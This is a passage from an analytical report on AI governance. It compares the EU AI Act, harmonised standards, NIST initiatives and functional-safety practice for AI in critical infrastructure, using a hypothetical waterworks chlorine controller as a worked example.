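For many runtime controls, the best compromise is to prescribe how well a protective function must perform. For example, a clause could require a device independent of the AI controller to keep the dose below 3.5 mg/L in tests at three different flows. The engineer can then choose the device, and the inspector can still test it. This works only for hazards that the standard's writer has thought of.

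### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest requirements, apart from outright bans, apply to high-risk systems, which include certain safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Suppose a company sold the chlorine controller to a European waterworks and it counted as high-risk. Four articles would matter most while it was running:

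- **Article 9, risk management.** The provider must run a risk management system throughout the controller's life. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, divide this duty into parts that include identifying risks, evaluating foreseeable misuse, reducing risks, specifying the operating environment and user skills, and testing. The provider has to define the metrics and thresholds before it tests.
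- **Article 14, human oversight.** People must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and halt it in a safe state. At the waterworks, a safe halt would mean switching to the fallback and keeping the dosing pump on.
- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** The system must achieve an "appropriate" level of all three. The provider states the accuracy in the instructions, and can use backups and fail-safe plans to make the system robust.
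- **Article 72, monitoring after sale.** The provider must collect and analyse data on the controller's performance for as long as it is in use, and check that it still complies. If one waterworks found that the controller underdosed during snowmelt, the provider could look for the same error at its other customers.

These articles are clear about who must act and fairly clear about what records to keep, but they let the provider choose most measures and thresholds. Article 9 is still more demanding than the NIST framework, because a provider cannot omit the thresholds and an authority can dispute them. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices and 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties.

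### The European standards in December 2026

Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, write them at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The provider may use another method, but must then justify it without that presumption.

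The standards are late. The Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which a new request moved to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the earlier consultation, called the Enquiry, was positive. They described this as exceptional and temporary. Comments from the Enquiry are then left for the next version, so a standard could go into use with faults already pointed out. The process has also drawn criticism for secrecy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more open.

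Dhiman reports that the slow arrival of standards was one of the stated reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, which took effect on 2 August 2026.

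The first standard to gain legal effect for high-risk AI, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for the provider's organisation, so a company could follow it and still have no agreed figure for how quickly an operator must be able to override a controller.

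The planned cybersecurity standard deals more directly with the running system, but CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* page lists it as unpublished, with a publication date of 12 January 2027. If the Commission takes 94 days to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers will have about seven and a half months to apply it before the December deadline. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from the European AI committee and 35 in development. The published standards include background reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, so fewer than 18 can help a provider show that its system complies.

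### What NIST's agent initiative has delivered

The United States has no equivalent set of standards for software agents, and NIST is encouraging industry to write them. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, released on 17 February 2026, sets out three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST promised research, guidelines and other results in the following months.

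So far these have mostly been consultations and preparatory documents:

- **Security.** Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats, that these threats hold back adoption, and that ordinary cybersecurity practices need adapting. Respondents asked the government for implementation guidance, information-sharing and standards.
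- **Identity.** A concept paper on how agents should prove who they are and what they may do drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In November the project to demonstrate the methods was still at the planning stage.
- **Security controls.** A related project will adapt NIST's general catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. By 20 October, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI, which covers models like the chlorine controller's but not agents.

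The ten incident practices that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October are more immediately useful, but they are voluntary guidance, and an agent cannot pass or fail them.

A buyer can write checkable clauses about access before there is a standard for agents. NIST's *Back to the Future* notes that existing identity standards, such as OAuth 2.0, already support short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. The waterworks could require that its ordering agent has its own credentials, that they expire within five minutes, and that they work only on the two approved suppliers' systems. A tester can check the clause by trying an expired credential, and then a valid one on the payroll system. The post also notes that there may be no standards yet for preventing approval fatigue.

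The initiative may matter more than its voluntary status suggests. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence procurement and what supervisors expect of regulated companies, so a draft guideline can become a contract requirement.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

The US government is relying on voluntary commitments and outside audits for the largest AI developers. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September.

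The auditors' deadline falls a month before the standards are due. Until the standards exist, an auditor can describe a company's controls and test them against the company's own claims, but cannot judge them against a common minimum.

If the standards require "adequate means of halting a model", each auditor will have to decide what is adequate. OpenAI's limit of 35 seconds for carrying out a halt order is easier to check, because an auditor could start a harmless job, order a halt and time it. Requiring this test every month would let outsiders compare the six companies.

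Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, objects that AI audits are typically one-off exercises commissioned by the vendor, that auditors use different methods, and that the results are not binding. Common minimum standards could fix the differences in method, but they would not by themselves make the results binding, and an auditor may still hesitate to fail the company that hired it. Publishing the test results would reduce that reluctance.

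### Does following the NIST framework settle whether to deploy?

Saparning's main claim is that an organisation can comply fully with the NIST framework and still not know whether a system is safe enough to deploy in a hospital or power grid. The framework produces descriptions of risks and plans for reducing them, but it does not license systems for deployment.

Under Manage 1.1 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation determines whether deployment should proceed, but its answer depends on a risk tolerance it chose itself. Suppose three copies of a chlorine controller have each run for three years without underdosing the water. At 95% confidence, the true rate is below one underdosing event every three years. A waterworks that tolerates one event every two years can deploy the controller, while one that tolerates one every ten years has to refuse it or collect more evidence.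 Both have followed the framework without learning whether a regulator or the town's residents would agree.

Saparning makes similar criticisms of ISO standards, which test whether an organisation followed the right procedures, and of the EU AI Act, whose conformity assessments rely on documents and happen only occasionally. The criticism of the Act is weaker because the Act legally bars providers from putting a high-risk system on the market until they complete the assessment, even though nobody issues a continuously updated permit for each site.

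Saparning proposes a deployment certificate based on five scores from 0 to 100, for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Each score must reach a threshold that the jurisdiction sets for that use. In safety-critical settings, the lower end of the score's confidence interval must also reach the threshold. If the threshold for human control in such a setting is 80, a system that scores 85 with an interval from 78 to 92 does not qualify. The authority can revoke the certificate after an incident or a change in the model.

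The separate thresholds work as hard gates, but the formula needs correcting. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, but requires a high score. Taken literally, this would favour the most dangerous systems, so the scale has to be reversed, as does the one for effects on third parties. The proposal leaves governments to set the thresholds, while NIST leaves this to organisations. Giving the decision to a public authority makes it more accountable, but someone still has to work out the values.

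A defender of the NIST framework could reply that voluntary frameworks were not meant to be licences. NIST designed its framework to help organisations in every sector manage risk, and a licence for a power grid would need rules that make no sense for a shop's chatbot. Licensed industries also need risk management. Saparning contrasts the framework with the certificates aviation regulators issue for aircraft, but those regulators also require airlines to run safety management systems that identify hazards and control risks.

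The defender could add that voluntary documents adapt faster than legislation, but this is not always true. NIST published its profile for generative AI 18 months after the framework, whereas the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the main high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027. Guidance can be issued quickly partly because its writers leave others to settle the disputed numbers. Even so, NIST has published no draft of its revised framework after almost four years, and its agent initiative has produced no standard in nearly ten months.

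The reply is weaker if a law rewards organisations for following a framework. Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence, although the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as Dhiman reports. When a company can cite a framework in court, following it is closer to holding a licence, so the public has good reason to want clauses that somebody can check.

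### Using several documents together

Most organisations will have to work with more than one of these documents. Dhiman compares ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act and finds that all three cover the system's whole life, centre on risk management, and call for documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. An organisation can therefore keep one register of controls and use the same evidence for more than one document. For example, the waterworks' record of weekly override drills would serve as evidence for Article 14 of the Act, the response times in NIST's Measure 2.6 and the performance reviews in ISO/IEC 42001.

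Dhiman also identifies differences that a shared register cannot remove:

- **Legal force.** A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish that a system complies with the Act. Dhiman calls treating it as proof a "category error" that could leave a company liable.
- **What each document governs.** The ISO standard applies to the organisation, while the Act applies to particular systems and the companies that provide or use them. A good company-wide policy on oversight does not show that the chlorine controller has a working override.
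- **How each document judges risk.** The Act classifies a system largely by its intended use, whereas NIST asks organisations to measure risk in context. A controller could be high-risk in law and have a low measured risk. Dhiman recommends recording both results, so that a favourable measurement does not hide a legal duty.
- **Software agents.** All three cover agents only partially.

Dhiman's scheme for combining the three documents is untested in the field, so nobody knows how much work it would save. It also cannot supply numbers that all three lack, such as a maximum time for taking over from a controller or a tolerable failure rate.

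A buyer can choose among them based on what it needs to know. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate helps to show whether a supplier is well organised, and the law determines whether the supplier may sell the system. If the waterworks needs evidence that an operator can take control of the chlorine pump within five minutes, it would have to write that requirement into the contract and run the drills.

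## Applying a general framework to critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the equipment and services that a country cannot do without for long, such as power, water and transport. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that when an AI model fails at a bank, a customer may get a needless fraud alert, but a failure at a utility can cut off power or water. Utilities and railways protected people from dangerous equipment long before NIST wrote its AI framework, and their methods largely determine what an AI system may do in a plant.

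### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly describe a plant's networks with the Purdue model, whose levels run from the devices that interact directly with the physical process up to office computers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US agency CISA, lists typical uses of AI at each level. The last column applies the model to the imaginary waterworks.

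| Level | Equipment | Typical use of AI | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps and valves | Supplying data to train models | Chlorine analyser and dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small trained models that detect anomalies or hold a safe state | The device that runs the pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble | AI chlorine controller and the operator's display |
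| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators | The store of plant records |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and software agents that plan and analyse | The agent that orders chlorine |

Language models mostly work at the top levels, often on data that the plant has exported. An error there usually takes hours or days to affect the process, which gives people time to notice it. That protection disappears if the agent has a standing connection down to the controllers, because anyone who takes over the agent can use the connection. CISA and its partners therefore prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system cannot connect back into it. The waterworks could send its stock readings to the ordering agent every hour. An attacker who controlled the agent could then place bad orders but could not control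 the pump.

### Safety instrumented systems and integrity levels

Many industrial plants where an accident could kill people have a safety instrumented system, which is separate from the ordinary controls and acts when it detects a specified dangerous condition. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2024) divides each of the system's functions into three parts. On a pressure vessel, a sensor measures the pressure, a logic solver compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, such as a shutdown valve, closes if the reading exceeds that limit.

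IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). The grades are based only on dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when needed. A shutdown valve that closes for no reason doesn't count, because it costs the plant money but usually hurts nobody. The standard limits the probability of failure when needed for functions that have to act once a year or less, and the number of dangerous failures per hour for those that work more often or continuously.

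| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running to show the hourly rate, one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 34,000 years |

The last column applies the rule for failure-free hours, at 95% confidence, to the upper limit of each band. SIL 2 requires a rate below one failure in a million hours, which takes about three million failure-free hours to show.

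Engineers can show that a valve is good enough without running it for 340 years. They know how often its parts fail because thousands of identical ones are in service, they can check every path through its simple logic, and they follow the development methods that the standard sets out for each level. Much less of this is possible with an AI model, because it has no parts with known failure rates and a neural network has far too many paths to check.

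To choose a level, engineers compare how often the danger would arise without the function with how often people can tolerate it. Suppose the AI controller at the waterworks would request a dangerous overdose once every two years, and the town tolerates one overdose a century. The device that caps the dose may then fail on at most

0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02

of the occasions when it is needed, which falls in the band for SIL 1. The weak point is the figure of once every two years, because a bad update could make the controller much worse overnight. A cautious engineer would assume that the controller is always asking for too much. The cap itself must then fail dangerously less than once in 100 years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour. That is still SIL 1, and the AI's failure rate has dropped out of the calculation.

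### Why AI usually stays outside the protection function

Without the cap, the AI controller alone would have to meet the limit of one overdose a century, and showing this from experience would take 300 years. If a simple device provides the protection instead, the proof of safety depends on that device, which engineers can test. Simplex is based on the same reasoning.

Existing standards also discourage the use of AI. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, which covers software, does not recommend AI above SIL 1 and is neutral about it at SIL 1. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in such industries, but "not recommended" is weaker, since a developer may still use the technique and justify the choice. That choice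 is hard to justify because it is an open question how to verify and validate machine-learned parts in safety-critical uses, as Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*.

iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment to a European railway software standard that would explicitly acknowledge the potential of AI in areas that are not safety-critical and give examples.

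Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned advice on whether its existing rules suit AI. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021) describes huge potential for AI to improve safety at nuclear sites. Its examples are autonomous vehicles that clean up old sites, software that alerts operators when safety systems may be under stress, and automation of simple tasks. None of these would replace the equipment that shuts down a reactor. The report is five years old and gives the consultants' view, which ONR may not share.

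AI can still be useful outside the protection function. In early 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, and the chemical company JSR let an AI system set the valves on a distillation column for 35 days. Operators had done this by hand because conventional controllers could not manage it. The companies reported that the product met its quality standards throughout, despite changes in the weather. The plant later adopted the system and reportedly used 40% less steam than under manual control.

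The seller and its customer reported these results, but steam meter readings are hard to dispute. The results are much weaker evidence of safety. Thirty-five days (840 hours) without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the system fails less than once every 280 hours. SIL 1 requires a failure rate at least 350 times lower.

### Two meanings of "safety"

One criticism of using a general AI framework in a plant is that AI developers and plant engineers mean different things by "safety". A supplier may report that its language model passed safety tests, meaning that it refused to help people build weapons. An engineer who reads this as a claim about functional safety could connect the model to equipment it was never tested with.

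To avoid confusion, CISA and its partners define "safety" at the start of their guidance. They use the word throughout to mean physical safety, "formally, functional safety". This treats the two terms loosely, because physical safety is broader than functional safety as IEC 61508 uses the term. A handrail, for example, keeps people physically safe but falls outside functional safety because it involves no control equipment.

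This criticism largely doesn't apply to NIST's definition of a safe system, which covers danger to life, health, property and the environment and is close to what a plant engineer means by "safe". The problem arises mainly between suppliers and buyers, and a buyer can avoid it by writing "functional safety" in the contract and naming the function and the integrity level.

### Deadlines and repeatable behaviour

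Equipment that protects a power line typically has to detect a short circuit and disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. Suppose an AI model checks the line 50 times a second and answers in time on 99.99% of checks. It makes 4.32 million checks a day, so about 430 answers a day arrive late, even though its average response time would look excellent.

CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of operational technology, and that this matters more when the AI takes part in control. The NIST framework sets no timing limit, but no single limit would suit both a power line and a water tank, so sector-specific documents would fill this gap better than a different general framework.

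Engineers also want control equipment to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. Developers of language models usually build in some randomness, so an engineer who repeats a failed test may not see the failure again. The chlorine controller's model is fixed between updates and can be fully deterministic, but it can still be wrong. If it underdoses during one storm, it will underdose whenever the same inputs recur, though engineers can reproduce the fault and fix it.

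### Rare catastrophes and small losses

Multiplying probability by consequence can make a catastrophe look like routine trouble. Suppose an electricity company has two kinds of fault:

- A local fault cuts off 100 homes for an hour, and there are 1,000 such faults a year. The loss is 100,000 home-hours a year.
- A regional blackout cuts off 500,000 homes for ten hours, once in 50 years. The loss is 5 million home-hours, which also averages 100,000 a year.

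The company's repair crews handle local faults every day. In a regional blackout, water pumps stop, phone masts run down their batteries and hospitals depend on their generators, so each hour without power does more harm than in a local fault.

NIST does not prescribe a formula for risk and gives priority to severe harm, so the criticism applies mainly to organisations that simply multiply likelihood by severity, which the framework does not forbid. Other fields have stricter rules. Under Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times as rare. An accident that kills ten people is tolerable at most once in 100,000 years, and one that kills 100 at most once in 10 million years.

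The small probability can itself be wrong. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, criticise the habit of multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the tiny result. If three protective devices each fail on one occasion in 100, and independently, all three fail together on one in a million. But suppose 5% of each device's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flooded control room, that disables all three. That cause alone gives

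0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or one occasion in 2,000, which is 500 times as often as the engineers calculated.

### Failures that spread between networks

On 14 August 2003 about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. An alarm program at an Ohio utility had stopped working without anyone noticing, so its operators did not realise they were losing transmission lines. The failure then spread through networks run by other companies. San Francisco's 2025 power cut spread from the electricity sector to transport, leaving robotaxis stopped in the road.

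AI can add links of this kind. Pendleton and colleagues note that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI helps run the energy grid and data centres need power, water and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) summarises an argument by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that one attack on AI models, data centres or hardware could affect several industries at once.

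A risk assessment for a single plant can easily miss the risk that many plants will lose their controllers at once. Suppose 500 waterworks each use an AI controller that is out of service one day in 1,000, so that on average half a controller is down each day. If the outages are independent, five or more controllers will be down on the same day only about once in 16 years. If all 500 instead rely on one supplier's online service, which is also down one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but all 500 go down together about every three years.

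Under Govern 6.2 of the NIST framework, organisations should plan for failures in high-risk systems supplied by others. But if 500 waterworks each make a sensible plan that relies on the same 20 contractors, those plans could fail when many of them need help at once. Only someone who can see all the plans, such as a regulator or a sector association, can spot this problem. It seems to me the most serious gap for infrastructure, because operators would not close it by each improving their own work.

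### Old equipment and missing records

Much of the framework's Measure function depends on an organisation having data. CISA and its partners report that many plants rely on older equipment without standard data formats, and that high-quality sensor data are hard to collect across scattered sites. Data on dangerous situations are especially hard to collect.

Older record systems often keep only hourly averages. If the chlorine residual at a waterworks falls to 0.1 mg/L for ten minutes and stays at 0.8 mg/L for the other 50, the recorded average is

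(10 × 0.1 + 50 × 0.8) ÷ 60 = 0.68 mg/L

which is comfortably within the plant's limits. A model fitted to these records would never meet the event, and testers who used them could not discover that it was missing.

New sensors eventually solve the problem, but a plant that installs them today will have few storms on record for years. Collecting detailed plant data in one place also creates a risk, because an attacker who steals it can plan a more precise attack. A small utility may reasonably decide that a conventional controller is the better purchase. The agencies recommend asking first whether an established technology would do the job.

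### Organisational causes

Kroll and colleagues argue that tests of AI models, including alignment and robustness tests, measure components, while safety depends on the whole system of people, organisations and incentives. In the disasters they discuss, people often knew about the hazard beforehand. Before *Challenger* exploded in 1986, some engineers knew that the space shuttle's rubber seals could fail in the cold. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, but there were important differences that nobody told the pilots about.

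An AI supplier could make Boeing's argument to the waterworks by pointing to 12 other plants where the chlorine controller has worked well. The engineers would need to ask how those plants' rivers differ from theirs and what the supplier has changed in the controller since.

Organisational decisions can also undo a calculation that was correct when engineers made it. Suppose the dose cap fails dangerously once in 100 years on average, and nobody notices a failure until the next test. The cap is then out of order, on average, for half the interval between tests after each failure. With annual tests, the chance of finding it out of order when needed is about

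0.01 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5%

If a manager saves money by testing every five years, the chance rises to 2.5%, above the 2% allowed in the earlier calculation. The device and the AI would be the same as before, and each component would still match its specification.

The NIST framework partly addresses this through its Govern function, which covers culture, roles and accountability. Kroll and colleagues would probably reply that an organisation can produce the documents without changing how it behaves. They call for senior safety staff, rewards for people who raise awkward objections, and honest reviews after near misses.

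The evidence comes from selected historical cases that ended badly. Many organisations that rush their work and dislike bad news never have a disaster, so the cases cannot show how much each fault raises the risk. They do show that a good score for a model does not protect against managers who ignore a known hazard.

### The guidance from nine agencies

CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in operational technology, set up governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafe practices. The guidance is voluntary and refers operators to the NIST framework for general risk management, so the agencies evidently see it as an addition to that framework.

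They report that current international AI technical standards are "broadly aligned" to office IT. All three standards they recommend concern the cybersecurity of AI, which supports this assessment. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers AI and functional safety, already existed, but it contains no requirements. An operator looking for an AI standard that specifies how quickly a controller must respond, or how often it may fail, would have found very little.

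The agencies also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the system's performance drops, but they give no values. At the waterworks, one threshold might be a difference of more than 0.3 mg/L between the predicted and measured residual in three successive five-minute readings. The water could still be within its limits then, so the plant would be withdrawing the AI for predicting poorly, before any harm occurred. This is stricter than switching only at a dangerous level, and it will cause more unnecessary switches.

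The agencies are blunter about language models, which they say operators almost certainly should not use to make safety decisions. They also want operators to limit active control by any AI without a person in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice. Taken literally, that limit would be hard to apply to the chlorine controller, which sets a dose 288 times a day. Their advice for systems that update control logic is more practical, because they suggest using safety thresholds or a second sensor to decide when a person must step in. The plant could require approval only for dose changes larger than 0.3 mg/L.

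The agencies encourage operators to explore explainability tools but say it is an open question whether these would be adequate for operational technology. This doubt matters because explainability is one of NIST's seven characteristics and some auditors will want a record of the reasons for a system's decisions. Until the question is settled, explanations can help staff find faults, but a plant should not count them as protection.

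The guidance is weakest on measurement. In a hypothetical business case for predicting generator failures 30 days ahead, the agencies set targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and limit network use to 80% of capacity. They also say that false alarms should be rare and that alerts should include enough context for operators to act on them without tiring, but they give no figure for false alarms, so two engineers could disagree about whether a system met that requirement.

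The advice on contracts is easier to check. Suppliers should disclose where AI is built into their products, say whether those products can work without a constant internet connection, and let the operator switch AI features off. An inspector can test the last two in an afternoon by disconnecting the product from the internet and switching off its AI features.

### NIST's concept note for infrastructure

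NIST has begun a profile that would adapt its framework to these sectors, but it exists only as a two-page outline, *Concept Note*, by Sheh and Stanley (7 April 2026). They want the profile to help operators choose risk management practices and to cover deterministic behaviour, explainability, graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Their examples range from robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers to AI that predicts a system's stability with "verifiable performance guarantees". The AI example is ambitious, given Ladkin's point that nobody has settled how to verify such components.

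The note can be compared with the criticisms above:

| Criticism | What the concept note offers | What a draft would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety" has two meanings | A plan to harmonise definitions | The definitions |
| No deadlines or determinism | Names deterministic behaviour as a need | Response times for each type of process |
| Rare catastrophes look like small losses | Nothing specific | A rule for weighing severe harm |
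| Failures spread between networks | More visibility across the AI supply chain | Joint plans and tests across operators |
| Old equipment lacks data | Names legacy systems, scattered assets and limited resources | The minimum data needed before AI takes control |
| Organisational causes | A request for examples of governance challenges | Checks on maintenance, incentives and ignored warnings |

The note therefore answers the criticism about vocabulary in principle and acknowledges the criticisms about determinism and old equipment, but it barely covers how failures spread. The closest example is a simulation of data centres that keeps them running in an emergency without overloading fragile utilities, which is a use of AI rather than a rule for managing shared risk. A two-page note cannot be expected to contain thresholds, so the omissions are things to look for in the draft, not yet faults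 in the profile.

NIST appears not to have published a draft of the profile or a collection of public comments since April. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's landing page for its AI work, still listed the profile as a concept note when NIST updated the page on 30 September 2026. On its *Concept Note* web page, NIST invites people to join a community of interest, which has a mailing list and a planned Slack channel for informal discussion. Views given there may shape the profile, but outsiders will find it hard to see who asked for what.

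A separate NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity has moved faster. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft came out in December 2025 and drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST has also drafted a revision of its main guide to securing operational technology, announced in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026). The draft adds water systems and freight rail to the sectors it introduces, and its comment period closed on 30 November. Both projects concern security, so neither establishes how well an AI controller must perform when it is not under attack.

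Even a finished profile would be voluntary, and Saparning's objection that following the framework does not determine whether to deploy a system would still apply.

### The case for a common framework

Despite these objections, a shared profile can be better than separate AI rules for each sector, because the same companies often sell to several sectors. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the profile is meant for sectors including energy, water and transportation. With separate rules, a supplier of pump controllers to all three would have to describe one product in three vocabularies, and a small waterworks could not easily use what a large electricity company had learned about it. Failures that cross sectors are also easier to investigate if everyone means the same thing by "failure", "fallback" and "incident".

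IEC 61508 is the best precedent. It is a general standard that other standards adapt to particular industries, such as IEC 61511 for chemical and similar plants and ISO 26262 for cars. It defines each safety integrity level (SIL) numerically, so an engineer who moves from an oil refinery to a chemical works still knows what SIL 2 means, but it does not tell a plant which level to choose. A profile could likewise define a few grades of response time or fallback reliability and leave each sector to decide which grade a given task needs, which is compatible with NIST's argument that thresholds depend on context.

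The comparison is limited because the grades in IEC 61508 depend on failure rates, which people can estimate for valves and relays, but nobody has an equally good way to estimate them for a neural network. Grades would work better for the equipment around the AI, including monitors, caps and overrides, than for the model itself.

The energy sector offers a more recent precedent, although it concerns cloud computing rather than AI. On 1 December 2026 the US Department of Energy published a voluntary cloud security profile based on NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, according to Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* (2026). The consultancy calls the profile a careful reference for operational technology but notes that it mentions NERC CIP, the mandatory security rules for the North American power grid, only once. An electricity company that adopts the profile still has to work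 out how to combine it with those rules, which the company can be fined for breaking. An AI profile for infrastructure could save operators that work by stating which existing safety and security rules apply in each sector and which take precedence.
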